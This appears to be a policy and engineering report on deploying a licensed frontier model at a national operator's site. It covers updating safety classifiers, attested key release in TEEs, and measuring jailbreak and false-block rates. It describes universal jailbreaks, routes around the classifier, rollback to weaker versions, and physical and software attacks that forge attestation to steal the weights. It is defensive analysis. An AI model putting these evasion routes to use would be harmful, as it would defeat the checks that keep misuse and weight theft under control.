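Anthropic took longer in a more serious case. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, three days after its release, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored access on its own services on 1 July, 19 days after the controls began.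 Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer. The 19 days include government review, so they do not show how long the fix took.

Fixing one attack rarely prevents similar ones. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its launch in July, and in every round it found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse, meaning jailbreaks that work on many different prohibited requests. It often found them within hours, though it had access to internal details that real attackers lack. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company has strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February and runs a 24-hour programme to deal with new findings.

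Companies find some of these attacks by watching their own traffic. The owner can't read the national cloud's prompts, so it has to rely on its other services, outside researchers and the national security agency. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it paid rewards for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired firms to watch public forums and black markets. Sangfor's staff start each update with a description of the threat and at least 30 examples. The agency's experts could write such examples themselves, without handing over anyone's prompts.

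### One update, from training to withdrawal

The sequence below is a design for the national cloud. It uses Sangfor's published practice for the first two steps.

1. The owner builds the new classifier. Sangfor retrains from the same base model each time, using all the examples it has kept, so its engineers can discard a bad update without leaving traces of it in the next one.
2. The owner evaluates it. Sangfor uses the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a classifier misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones. It releases an update that scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than 5 points on any earlier one.
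3. The owner signs the update. The agency inspects it and adds its own signature.
4. Both parties add the new measurement to the release policy, and the key broker now accepts the old version and the new one.
5. The operator restarts 2 of the 20 copies with the new classifier and watches them for a few hours.
6. If they work properly, the operator moves the other 18, a few at a time.
7. The owner withdraws the old measurement.

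Sangfor's limit in step 2 compares each version only with the one before, so small losses can add up. Five successive updates could each lower the score on the same older threat by almost 5 points and still pass, for a total loss of nearly 25 points. In practice, the score on Sangfor's first new threat fell only from 96.7 to 96.2 over the next five versions. An owner can limit the total loss by comparing each update's score with the best earlier one.

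Good scores on test questions are not enough for release, either. Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding infrastructure can make even a good classifier fail, and recommend testing the whole system in each environment where it will run. For the national cloud, this means running known attacks against the two copies in step 5, on the operator's own hardware. Without such tests, a fix can go unverified. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and that OpenAI then released several updates, but the institute could not verify the final version. An attestable audit would let the owner test the copies without giving the agency its working attacks.

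The two copies also show how the update affects ordinary users. If the national cloud normally blocks 2,000 requests a day, these two would account for about 200. A rise to 300 would be far too large to be chance, and an approved expert could check a sample to see whether the new classifier was blocking more attacks or more harmless questions.

Updating copies in stages protects the service but does little to stop attackers until the last old copy is updated or shut down. If 19 of 20 copies have the new classifier and requests go to copies at random, an attacker who sends the same request 20 times has a 64% chance of reaching the old one (1 − 0.95²⁰). An operator can bypass the random routing and send its own requests straight to the old copy.

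### When to withdraw the old version

If the owner withdraws the old measurement too early, part of the service can shut down. Suppose only 12 of 20 copies have moved to the new version when the old leases end. The other eight stop, and each remaining copy has to handle about 167,000 requests a day instead of 100,000. If the new version then proves faulty, the operator cannot restart the old one.

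The owner can reduce this risk by withdrawing the old version in two stages. In the first, the broker does not start any copy with the old classifier, but it keeps renewing the leases of copies already running. A copy that crashes during this stage therefore has to restart with the new classifier. In the second stage, the broker stops renewing the old leases, and the remaining copies shut down when their leases run out. The owner can set the dates for both stages when it issues the update, so the operator can schedule restarts for quiet hours.

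Other organisations' work can also delay a withdrawal. In NVIDIA's Kubernetes edition, a new classifier image may need a new runtime policy, which the model owner does not control alone. If the operator installs a driver patch in the same week, the approved list needs that combination too. The owner should confirm that a restarted copy can get a key under the new policy before removing the old policy.

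### A new image or a new package

An owner can update the classifier by replacing the whole serving image. The new measurement then identifies everything in the image, so the parties know what they have approved. But every copy has to restart, load the model's weights again and go through another key release. The agency may also feel obliged to inspect the entire image, even if the owner has changed only one threshold.

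The alternative is a signed package that contains only the classifier's weights, settings and version number. A small measured program, the loader, checks the signature and loads the package. Only the classifier stage has to restart, and the large model can stay in protected memory, although the copy serves no users during the change. The stack reports the package's hash when it next renews its lease, so the broker can confirm which classifier is running.

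The package should use a file format that cannot contain executable code. The agency can then inspect the loader once and treat later packages as data, though it still has to test what the classifier does. The package should also list the model versions it fits, or the loader might pair a new probe with old weights.

For the national cloud, packages suit routine changes to the classifier's weights and settings, but any change to the inference program or the loader needs a new image.

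### Preventing a return to an old classifier

Operators can still downgrade signed packages. If version 42 blocks an attack that version 41 missed, an operator who dislikes the stricter filter can restart the stack with version 41. A loader that checks only signatures will accept the older version because the owner's signature on it is still valid.

A minimum version number prevents this. The loader rejects any package numbered below the minimum, even if its signature is valid. The broker can send the stack the current minimum in each signed lease, as it can with the list of revoked certificates. When the owner raises the minimum from 41 to 42, a copy still running version 41 receives the new minimum at its next renewal. It then has to load the new package or stop when its current lease ends.

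The owner should raise the minimum version only when older versions have a serious weakness. Raising it with every release would leave the operator with no earlier version to fall back on if a release proved faulty. If the owner has raised the minimum to version 42 and that version proves faulty, it can reissue the contents of version 41 as version 43, with a stricter threshold to catch some of the attacks that version 41 missed.

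The release policy needs the same protection, since someone could restore a broker from a backup that still contains the old minimum. At a connected site, the owner runs the broker and can prevent this itself. At the offline site, the replicated ledger that protects the quotas can also record the highest policy number the site has used, though resetting the whole group would erase that record too.

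### How long the site remains exposed

The time from discovering an attack to closing the last opening is

exposure = fix + review + wait for delivery + installation + expiry of old leases.

The table applies this to the national cloud. All the figures are assumed and given in days. They include one day for a fix, which is close to Sangfor's timing, and two for review. At the offline site, the installation time includes ending the old leases, because the agency's broker is on the local network.

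| Case | Fix | Review | Wait | Install | Leases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Connected, with 30-minute leases | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | Almost 0 | About 4 |
| Connected, with a 14-day test by the operator | 1 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Offline, with quarterly deliveries | 1 | 2 | Up to 90 | 7 | Included | Up to 100 |
| Offline, with monthly deliveries | 1 | 2 | Up to 30 | 7 | Included | Up to 40 |
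| Offline, with quarterly deliveries and a difficult fix | 14 | 2 | Up to 90 | 7 | Included | Up to 113 |
| Offline, with an emergency courier | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Included | 8 |

At 2 million requests a day, the outdated classifier would screen 10 million requests in the basic connected case and up to 200 million in the basic offline case. If fixes are equally likely to be ready at any point in the quarter, the average wait is 45 days and the average exposure is 55 days. These figures count from when the owner learns of the attack, which someone may already have been using for weeks.

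Faster engineering makes little difference at the offline site. A fix that takes two weeks instead of a day adds 13% to the longest exposure, whereas switching from quarterly to monthly deliveries cuts it by 60%. Fixes also accumulate between quarterly deliveries. At Sangfor's pace of seven fixes a month, each delivery would contain about 21.

An offline operator therefore has good reason to start with a stricter classifier. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. According to Anthropic, many jailbreaks only get these borderline requests through, so a wider margin can make a newly discovered weakness less dangerous while the site waits for an update. But a wider margin also blocks more lawful work, and the operator's customers would have to put up with that for months.

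### What the operator can reasonably demand

An operator has good reason not to install every classifier update on the day it arrives, because an update could suddenly interrupt work such as a ministry's software project. Anthropic's July classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including some with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

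The categories can also be political. One of the subjects Sangfor added in 2026 was misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Another country's government might regard that category as censorship on China's behalf, and would want to know about it before the classifier started blocking its officials. The agency can check for such categories by reading the list and testing the classifier with questions about local politics.

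Before an update takes effect, the operator can run the new classifier beside the old one on live traffic. Both score each exchange inside the TEE, but only the old one can block it. After a day, the stack reports how many requests the new classifier would have blocked in each category and for each customer type. If it would have blocked 3% of hospital requests instead of 0.1%, the operator has evidence for an objection. The test needs extra computing power and leaves the old classifier's weakness open for another day.

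A veto is harder to grant. If the agency refuses the new classifier and the owner withdraws the old one, the service stops. If the owner has no right to withdraw the old one during a dispute, the agency can keep it in use indefinitely by refusing every update. The agency's refusal should therefore delay an update for a fixed period, and the licence should specify what happens when that period ends.

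### Rules for urgent fixes, disputes and lapsed support

The following rules would be a workable starting point for the connected national cloud. The time periods are examples, and the offline site would need longer ones.

| Situation | What the operator gets | What the owner gets | When time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine update | 14 days to inspect and test | A fixed date for ending the old version | The old version lapses after 30 days |
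| Urgent fix | One day to inspect a package that contains no new code | A stricter threshold on the old version at once | The old version lapses after 3 days |
| Disputed update | An independent laboratory's decision within 10 days | A stricter threshold until the decision | The laboratory's decision binds both sides |
| Lapsed support | Continued service for 90 days | A narrower list of users and permitted subjects after that | The service stops after 180 days |

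The parties need to agree in advance on what counts as urgent, or the owner could use the shorter deadline for everything. A draft scale from Anthropic rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. The licence could define levels 3 and 4 as urgent if the laboratory confirms the rating. Other kinds of misuse would need a separate scale.

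Even with a scale, people may disagree about a rating. Anthropic thought the bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension was minor because much weaker models could produce the same results, but the US government thought the report was serious enough to restrict exports. A laboratory that both sides chose before any incident would be more likely to settle such a disagreement quickly.

Some jailbreaks exploit a basic ability of the model, and Anthropic expects these to take a long time to fix. The owner therefore also needs measures it can use immediately, such as lowering the threshold or closing an interface. At the offline site, the owner could telephone to ask for a lower threshold, since the stack already lets the operator make the filter stricter without a new signature. A willing operator could do this within hours, long before the courier delivered a new classifier.

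The laboratory should treat complaints about hidden functions differently from complaints about blocked work. If the agency suspects that an update leaks data, the old version should stay in use until the laboratory has examined the new one. If the complaint is that the update blocks too many medical questions, the operator can install it everywhere except on a few copies reserved for hospitals. Those copies would keep the old classifier, and the stack would check each hospital's signed credential before answering. The release policy must explicitly allow this exception and set an end date for it.

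Support can lapse because a contract ends, the owner goes out of business or a government forbids further deliveries. The export controls on Fable 5 took effect immediately and lasted 18 days. If the national cloud's classifier expired after 14 days without an update, a similar ban on deliveries would shut down every hospital's access. With a 90-day limit, the hospitals would keep access through such a ban, but attackers would have three months to exploit whatever they discovered. The owner could instead leave the training data with the independent laboratory and authorise it to sign updates if deliveries stop. An export ban might cover that arrangement too, so the operator should ask its lawyers before relying on it.

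## Test how the operator could remove or avoid the safeguards

An operator who dislikes the latest classifier may look for a way to use the model without it. The model owner should look for those ways first, ideally before it sends the real weights. For each kind of weakness, it can ask what an operator would gain and which control is supposed to stop the operator, without needing to plan an attack in detail.

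Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the network, the storage and the programs that start the protected machine. That assumption is good for designing the stack but less useful for deciding which operators to license, because they differ in what they want and how far they would go to get it.

### Three kinds of operator

A careless operator only wants the service to work. Its engineers turn on debugging and forget to turn it off, or they put off a firmware patch because it requires a restart. If the key broker then refuses to release the key, they read the error message and fix the problem. A good release policy therefore catches most of these mistakes.

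A commercially motivated operator loses money whenever the classifier blocks a paying customer. It controls the host software, the customer accounts and the network, and its technicians can open the servers. It would probably use a gap that was cheap to exploit and easy to explain away, such as a setting that nobody measured. But it could also lose its licence, and the owner could sue it. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to make attacks on a TEE not "economically or logically viable". That standard is adequate for a commercial operator as long as attacks stay expensive.

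A state-backed operator may want the weights, or unscreened answers for its intelligence services. It has skilled engineers and unlimited access to the hardware. Losing the licence may not deter it, because by then it would have the weights.

The national cloud could be any of these, and it could change from one to another after an election or a change of management.

### Parts that the evidence leaves out

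An operator can weaken the classifier by changing something the evidence does not cover, such as the unmeasured threshold in the earlier example, but the weights stay protected.

The evidence also has to show which mode the machine is running in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that debug mode lets someone outside the TEE watch the program inside it. They add that if a stack can decrypt the weights in debug mode, somebody can probably decrypt them outside the TEE. The broker therefore has to refuse any stack in debug mode, even when an engineer wants to use that mode for an urgent repair.

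Measuring the serving stack also doesn't help if an attacker has tampered with the tools that build it, because the owner will then measure and approve a tampered stack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which a build process downloaded its tools over an unencrypted connection, so anyone on the network could have replaced them. Two parties who built the stack separately and compared results would notice a difference, unless both had downloaded the same bad tool.

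Any list of measured parts may be incomplete, so the owner should test everything the operator supplies at launch the same way it tests the classifier's settings, by changing one item at a time.

### Approved programs that can give up the weights

A flaw in an approved program can be much worse than a missing measurement, because the program handles the decrypted weights. The operator is well placed to exploit such a flaw, since it can send the stack any request and runs many of the servers the stack connects to. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even a routine component, such as the one that looks up network addresses, could have a bug that a hostile server can trigger.

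The main defence is to keep unneeded software and connections out of the TEE. The owner can also limit how much data leaves. If the national cloud's answers average 600 tokens, or about 2.4 kB of text, all 20 copies together send roughly 4.8 GB a day. With a limit set at that rate, an attacker would need about 200 days to copy out a terabyte of weights. But an attacker who takes over the program that enforces the limit can switch it off, so the limit works best in a separate measured program.

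An attacker could also exploit an old version of the software. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which an attacker starts a retired program with a known flaw because the key service still accepts it. This could expose the whole model, which is worse than the prohibited answers an outdated classifier lets through, so the owner should give the flawed version no grace period. As soon as the owner learns of the flaw, the broker should stop releasing keys to that version and stop renewing its leases, even if that interrupts the national service.

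Some flaws will remain undiscovered. For the most dangerous models, the RAND report recommends that owners employ experts to look for unknown vulnerabilities in the systems that protect the weights, including the confidential-computing components.

### Second routes and altered messages

An operator who can reach the model without going through the classifier can get unchecked answers. Binding the inference program to the classifier closes the known routes around it, but a later update can open a new one, for example by adding a monitoring page that also accepts prompts. The reviewer should scan for open ports after every change to the stack. An operator who used such a route on one copy for a week could get 700,000 unchecked answers, but the owner could then end the misuse by refusing to renew that copy's lease.

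An operator can also alter requests and answers without rerouting them. If its gateway could read requests, the operator could remove the part that would trigger the classifier, then restore the meaning in the answer. It could also edit an answer after the classifier had approved it, perhaps to delete a safety warning, and let the customer blame the model. Encryption between the customer's software and the TEE prevents both, and a receipt makes changes to an answer detectable.

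That encryption protects customers only if their software is connected to the right machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the usual method of encrypting internet connections. A customer can verify a genuine server and still encrypt data for a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

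The weakness arises because the protocol checks which software is running but not where the server is. The owner should therefore have a specialist analyse the exact protocol that the national cloud uses. Customers' software could also check that the evidence comes from one of the site's registered machines, though this alone may not prevent diversion.

None of this constrains prompts the operator writes itself. The operator can disguise them as any customer could, and whether they are caught then depends only on how good the classifier is.

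### An operator who controls the verifier or key broker

Whoever controls the broker can approve a stack with no classifier, or simply take the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep it:

| Where the key service runs | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud's own key service, in the owner's account | Easy to set up, often with built-in support for TEEs | The cloud can reach it, and an intruder in the owner's account can edit the policy |
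| A machine that the owner controls | The cloud cannot edit the policy | The owner has to build it securely and protect an outside connection |
| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, because some TEEs have no permanent storage |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the third option. This option needs care in a licensed deployment, because a modified stack on the same site must not be able to use the key.

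In the offline national cloud, joint signatures limit what the security agency can approve, but they would not stop an administrator from replacing the broker's software or copying the key from its memory. The broker should therefore run in its own TEE, and the owner should check that TEE's evidence before loading the key. A state could still attack the broker's hardware.

Monitoring key releases also helps. Suppose the broker has released 23 keys since the service started. The 20 copies account for 20 of them and the operator's two reported restarts account for two more, so one release still needs an explanation. The owner needs its own record of the releases, because an operator who controlled the broker could delete the unexplained entry.

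Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service disconnected until someone needs it. Part of the broker has to stay online, because the national cloud's copies renew their leases every ten minutes, or 2,880 times a day in total. The owner could split the broker into an online service that renews leases and a separate one that holds the key and connects only for approved starts. A copy that crashed at night could then restart only after someone connected the key service.

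### Compromised hardware keys

All these controls rely on the keys that chips use to sign attestation evidence. An operator with a stolen signing key could forge evidence that it was running the approved stack, including the classifier, while running something else. The broker would then seal the model's key to a program the operator chose. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has already extracted the key that made it.

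Physical attacks published in 2025 and 2026 have undermined attestation on some current hardware. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on confidential virtual machines on recent Intel and AMD processors. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that TEE.fail can extract a key that Intel's attestation depends on. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that forged evidence with nonsensical measurements passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. SecurityWeek reports that the attack also broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's confidential virtual machine. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues) showed that brief physical access was enough to forge attestation on Intel's TDX.

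When TEE.fail appeared, The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used it outside research. This offers an owner limited reassurance, because an operator who had extracted a key would have good reason to hide it.

#### What the chip makers guarantee

Intel and AMD both exclude this kind of physical attack from their guarantees. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it does not plan to mitigate TEE.fail. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel does not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same answer about another physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

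A software update could not fully solve the problem. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and a related attack to how current processors encrypt memory, and concludes that a fix requires hardware changes.

The companies sometimes go beyond their guarantees. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes an attack that requires physical access and is outside the threat model, but AMD supplied firmware fixes as an extra layer of defence. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the technology, adds that current firmware checks for one type of memory tampering at startup and reports the completed check in its evidence. A broker can require that report before releasing a key.

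A TEE is, however, meant to withstand software attacks by an operator who controls the host. *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* describes a flaw that a malicious host could exploit, for which AMD issued fixes. In August, Intel (2026) released updates for a high-severity flaw in TDX on some Xeon 6 processors. These fixes protect the weights only if the operator installs them, so the release policy should set a minimum firmware version, and the owner should raise it when a serious fix is released.

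Some software attacks have also compromised attestation. Tom's Hardware describes a 2026 attack called Fabricked that let a malicious host forge AMD's attestation evidence without physical access, and XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports another attack with the same result. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reports that researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind attestation keys on EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD server processors. Someone with that secret could sign false evidence of whatever firmware version the policy required, so the owner would do better to exclude that generation than to rely on a minimum version.

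#### Who guards the building

*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. This helps a customer who rents a machine from a careful cloud company, but it helps the owner of the model weights much less when the operator is the suspected attacker, because the guards work for the operator.

De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and government compulsion as ways an attacker might get access. One short visit can be enough, so annual inspections would leave long gaps. For the national cloud, the owner could ask for servers shipped under seal from the factory, two-person access to the machine room, cameras whose recordings the operator cannot delete, and an inspection after every repair. These measures make secret tampering harder for a company, but a government that controls the building, the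 inspectors and the recordings can get around them.

The broker should also keep a register of the site's chips and refuse requests from any other chip, even a genuine one. An operator would then have to attack a machine that the owner already knows about, instead of buying a server elsewhere, attacking it at leisure and using its signing key to request the model. Google already collects servers' identifying details for its connected product, so keeping a register should be manageable.

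RAND's two highest security levels call for a trusted execution environment (TEE) with protection against physical attack, which AMD's and Intel's guarantees do not cover. An owner whose model needs that level of protection therefore has a strong reason not to place the model in a building run by a state the owner distrusts, however good the classifier is.

### Why weight theft matters most

Most ways around a safeguard benefit the operator temporarily. A weaker threshold lets prohibited answers through until someone notices, and resetting a quota allows extra requests. In each case, the owner can still change the release policy or let the leases expire.

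Once someone has copied the decrypted weights, the external safeguards and any future updates no longer apply to that copy, and only the trained refusals remain. The thief can run the copy on ordinary servers, which don't need a broker's permission, and can pass it on to people the owner doesn't know.

Ansari distinguishes safeguards inside a model, which fine-tuning can remove, from a separate classifier or an account limit, which can survive if somebody else controls the platform. A thief controls both the weights and the platform, and so can remove both kinds of safeguard.

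An operator could also steal the weights in two stages, by copying the encrypted files on the first day and then waiting for a chance to get the key. Changing the key would not protect the copy already taken. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise owners not to protect too many copies with one key. If each site had its own key, a key leaked elsewhere would not open the national cloud's files, but a successful theft at any site would still expose the same model.

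Blocking a slightly larger share of prohibited requests does little good if a known flaw exposes the weights, so the owner should fix such flaws first. When the owner cannot tell whether a fault affects only the classifier or also the key, it should stop key releases before investigating.

### How Ansari rates the available controls

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy compares attestation with other ways of governing a model in use. Of its 20 mechanisms, six monitor use, seven verify claims about it and seven enforce limits. Ansari first rated how ready each was, using published research and the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and, in less detail, Amazon.

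| Readiness | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying technology in production at a major provider | 15 | Output filtering |
| Needs integration or larger scale, perhaps 2 to 3 years | 2 | Attested inference in a TEE |
| Needs research, perhaps 5 to 10 years | 2 | Cryptographic proof that a model produced an answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Energy monitoring for each request |

The top rating means only that a provider sells or uses the underlying technology, not that it would work against someone trying to defeat it. Ansari therefore rated each mechanism again, as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable, against 12 kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer, the user and someone who fine-tunes the model. When unsure between two ratings, Ansari chose the more pessimistic one.

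The results depend heavily on the adversary. Against a user with few resources, 13 of the 20 mechanisms are adequate. Against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself, 17 are inadequate and three are only partially adequate. Output filtering is inadequate even against a deployer of medium capability, who can host the model and turn the filter off.

Attested key release is meant to remove that last option, so the national cloud's operator would have a harder time than the deployer Ansari describes. Attestation, rate limits and signed records of an AI agent's tool use are the three mechanisms with a partial rating against a state. Ansari does not rate attestation adequate, partly because a state could compromise the chip maker's keys or the attestation service. The physical attacks strengthen that concern, since an operator may be able to get a signing key from its own server.

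To check the taxonomy's reliability, a second person rated the readiness of seven randomly chosen mechanisms. They agreed with Ansari on five and rated the other two one step more cautiously. Ansari measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones, and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement would have changed either figure noticeably.

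The check covered readiness rather than performance against adversaries, so the finding about states rests on Ansari's own judgement. The reasoning is easy to follow, though, because most of the mechanisms need the deployer's cooperation and a state can withhold it.

### An acceptance test

A reviewer can test many of these weaknesses before the real weights arrive by using the site's own machines with a dummy key and a small, harmless model in place of the licensed one. The reviewer should choose which changes to test, watch the launches and keep a separate record. Testing only a sample of machines is risky. If someone has altered one of the national cloud's 20 copies, a reviewer who tests three at random has an 85% chance of missing it.

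The first test in each table should succeed. Otherwise, a broken system that refused everything would pass.

| Launch | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Start the approved stack on a registered machine | The broker releases the test key and records the release |
| Remove the classifier | The broker refuses the key and records which measurement differed |
| Weaken one classifier setting, then repeat for every other setting | The stack stops before requesting the key, or the broker refuses it |
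| Start the approved stack in debug mode | The broker refuses the key |
| Start a retired version that has a known flaw | The broker refuses the key, even though the owner's old signature is valid |
| Use firmware below the minimum version, or a GPU in the wrong mode | The broker refuses the key |
| Use a genuine machine that is not on the site's register | The broker refuses the key |
| Send evidence from an earlier launch | The broker refuses it because the challenge is old |
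| Submit a release policy that only the operator has signed | The broker rejects it and keeps the current policy |

The reviewer then starts the approved stack again and tests the running service:

| Request or action | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Send a harmless question through the normal route | The user gets an answer and a valid receipt |
| Send a harmless phrase that the classifier has orders to block, through every permitted interface | The stack blocks it each time and counts the block |
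| Try to reach the inference program directly | The program refuses the connection |
| Change an encrypted request on its way to the TEE | The stack rejects the whole request |
| Change an answer after it leaves the TEE | The customer's software rejects it |
| Stop the classifier halfway through an answer | The user gets an error and no further text |
| Try to log in, run a command or copy a file from the stack | The stack refuses, and nothing leaves the TEE |
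| Make the stack contact an address that is not on its list | The stack refuses the connection |
| Use up a customer's quota, restart all 20 copies and try again | The stack still refuses the customer |
| Withdraw permission to run | Every copy stops when its lease ends and needs a new key release to restart |

If the broker releases the test key when it should refuse, the owner should withhold the real weights until the site has fixed the fault and passed the whole test again. The reviewer should also repeat the relevant tests after each update, repair or network change, since any of these can break a safeguard that worked when first tested.

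The tables omit forged hardware evidence because the broker could not tell a good forgery from genuine evidence. To assess that risk, the reviewer has to inspect the machines, check their delivery records and compare the processor models with the latest published attacks. If attackers can extract the attestation keys from any processor at the site, the reviewer should record a failure even if every launch and request gave the expected result.

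## Measure how much prohibited use still gets through

A site can pass all of those tests and still answer prohibited requests, because the tests check whether the classifier runs, not how often it is right. Even if the attestation is genuine and the national cloud's classifier reads every prompt and answer, the model owner still has to find out how many prohibited requests are answered and how many permitted requests go unanswered.

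### Error rates when misuse is rare

Recall is the share of prohibited requests that a classifier blocks. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted requests that it blocks, and precision is the share of blocked requests that are prohibited.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of the national cloud's requests is prohibited, or 20 a day out of 2 million. A classifier with 90% recall blocks 18 of them and misses 2. If its false-positive rate is 0.1%, it also blocks about 2,000 permitted requests, so its precision is

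18 / (18 + 2,000) ≈ 0.9%.

More than 99% of blocked requests therefore broke no rule. This would happen even with a good classifier, because permitted requests outnumber prohibited ones by 100,000 to 1.

Changing the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. The rates below are assumed, and a real classifier would have its own.

| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Caught per day | Missed per day | Permitted requests blocked per day | Precision |
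|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 60% | 0.01% | 12 | 8 | 200 | 5.7% |
| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 18 | 2 | 2,000 | 0.9% |
| Stricter | 99% | 1% | 19.8 | 0.2 | 20,000 | 0.1% |

The looser setting blocks about 17 permitted requests for each prohibited one it stops. The middle setting stops six more prohibited requests but blocks 1,800 more permitted ones, or 300 for each additional prohibited request stopped. The stricter setting stops fewer than two more than the middle one, and blocks another 10,000 permitted requests for each. An owner might accept blocking that many permitted requests to stop one about nerve agents, but not to stop one for explicit fiction, so each category needs its own threshold.

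Human review would not easily fix the mistakes. Reviewing a day's 2,018 blocks at two minutes each would take 67 hours and require reviewers to read confidential prompts. At 90% recall, half the blocks would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.0009%, roughly 1/110 of the rate in the middle row.

These figures all depend on how common misuse is, which the owner can only guess. If 1 request in 1,000 were prohibited, the middle setting would have a precision of 47%, but it would miss 200 prohibited requests a day. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids the popular F1 score for this reason. F1 combines precision and recall, so it changes with the share of harmful examples in the test. The middle setting would score 0.95 out of 1 on a test set that is half harmful, but only 0.02 on the national cloud's traffic.

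### What testers have measured

Two well-known results for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers come from different systems. Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports described a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would be 880,000 requests a day in the national cloud.

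The second system was practical to deploy. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds not in its training data, while the model alone blocked 14%. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. However, it covered only chemical weapons, and the bounty hunters never attacked it. So in 2025, neither system had both undergone the long human test and shown a low refusal rate.

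Cunningham and colleagues later measured both on the same systems, using eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk weakness if it got answers to more than five of the questions that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Red-team attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Universal jailbreaks in the test | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
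| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The zero for the third system means that no attack matched the full detail of an unguarded model, a higher bar than the half used in the other rows. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

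The final system had the lowest rate of weaknesses, but testers found only one in about 1,736 hours of attacks. If it were only as robust as the third system, testers would find 1.7 weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 48% of the time. If it were no better than the first system, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is plausible, but the test was too small to establish its size.

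The classifier's refusal rate is much more reliable because it comes from a month of real traffic. At that rate, 0.05%, the national cloud would block 1,000 requests a day. Even if the classifier caught every prohibited request, only 20 of those blocks (2%) would be correct. The classifier covers only the weapons categories, so a licence that banned fraud and surveillance would need more classifiers, each with its own false alarms.

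Llama Guard 3 did much worse in Jin and colleagues' study of attested guardrails. On a public set of toxic and harmless chats, it caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of its warnings were correct. It passed 89% of the safe examples and so wrongly flagged the other 11%. These figures imply that about 23% of the test examples were unsafe. With the same error rates in the national cloud, Llama Guard would catch 11 of the 20 prohibited requests and block 220,000 permitted ones. Only about 1 in 20,000 of its warnings would be correct, compared with 59% in the test.

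These results do not show how much better Anthropic's classifiers are than Llama Guard. Llama Guard's recall is the share of stored toxic examples it caught, while Cunningham and colleagues counted how often paid attackers found a method that worked on most of a set of weapons questions. A rate of one weakness in 198,000 attempts does not mean the classifier caught every other harmful request, since an attack that got answers to only five questions did not count. A fair comparison would need the same requests, definition of harm and false-positive rate.

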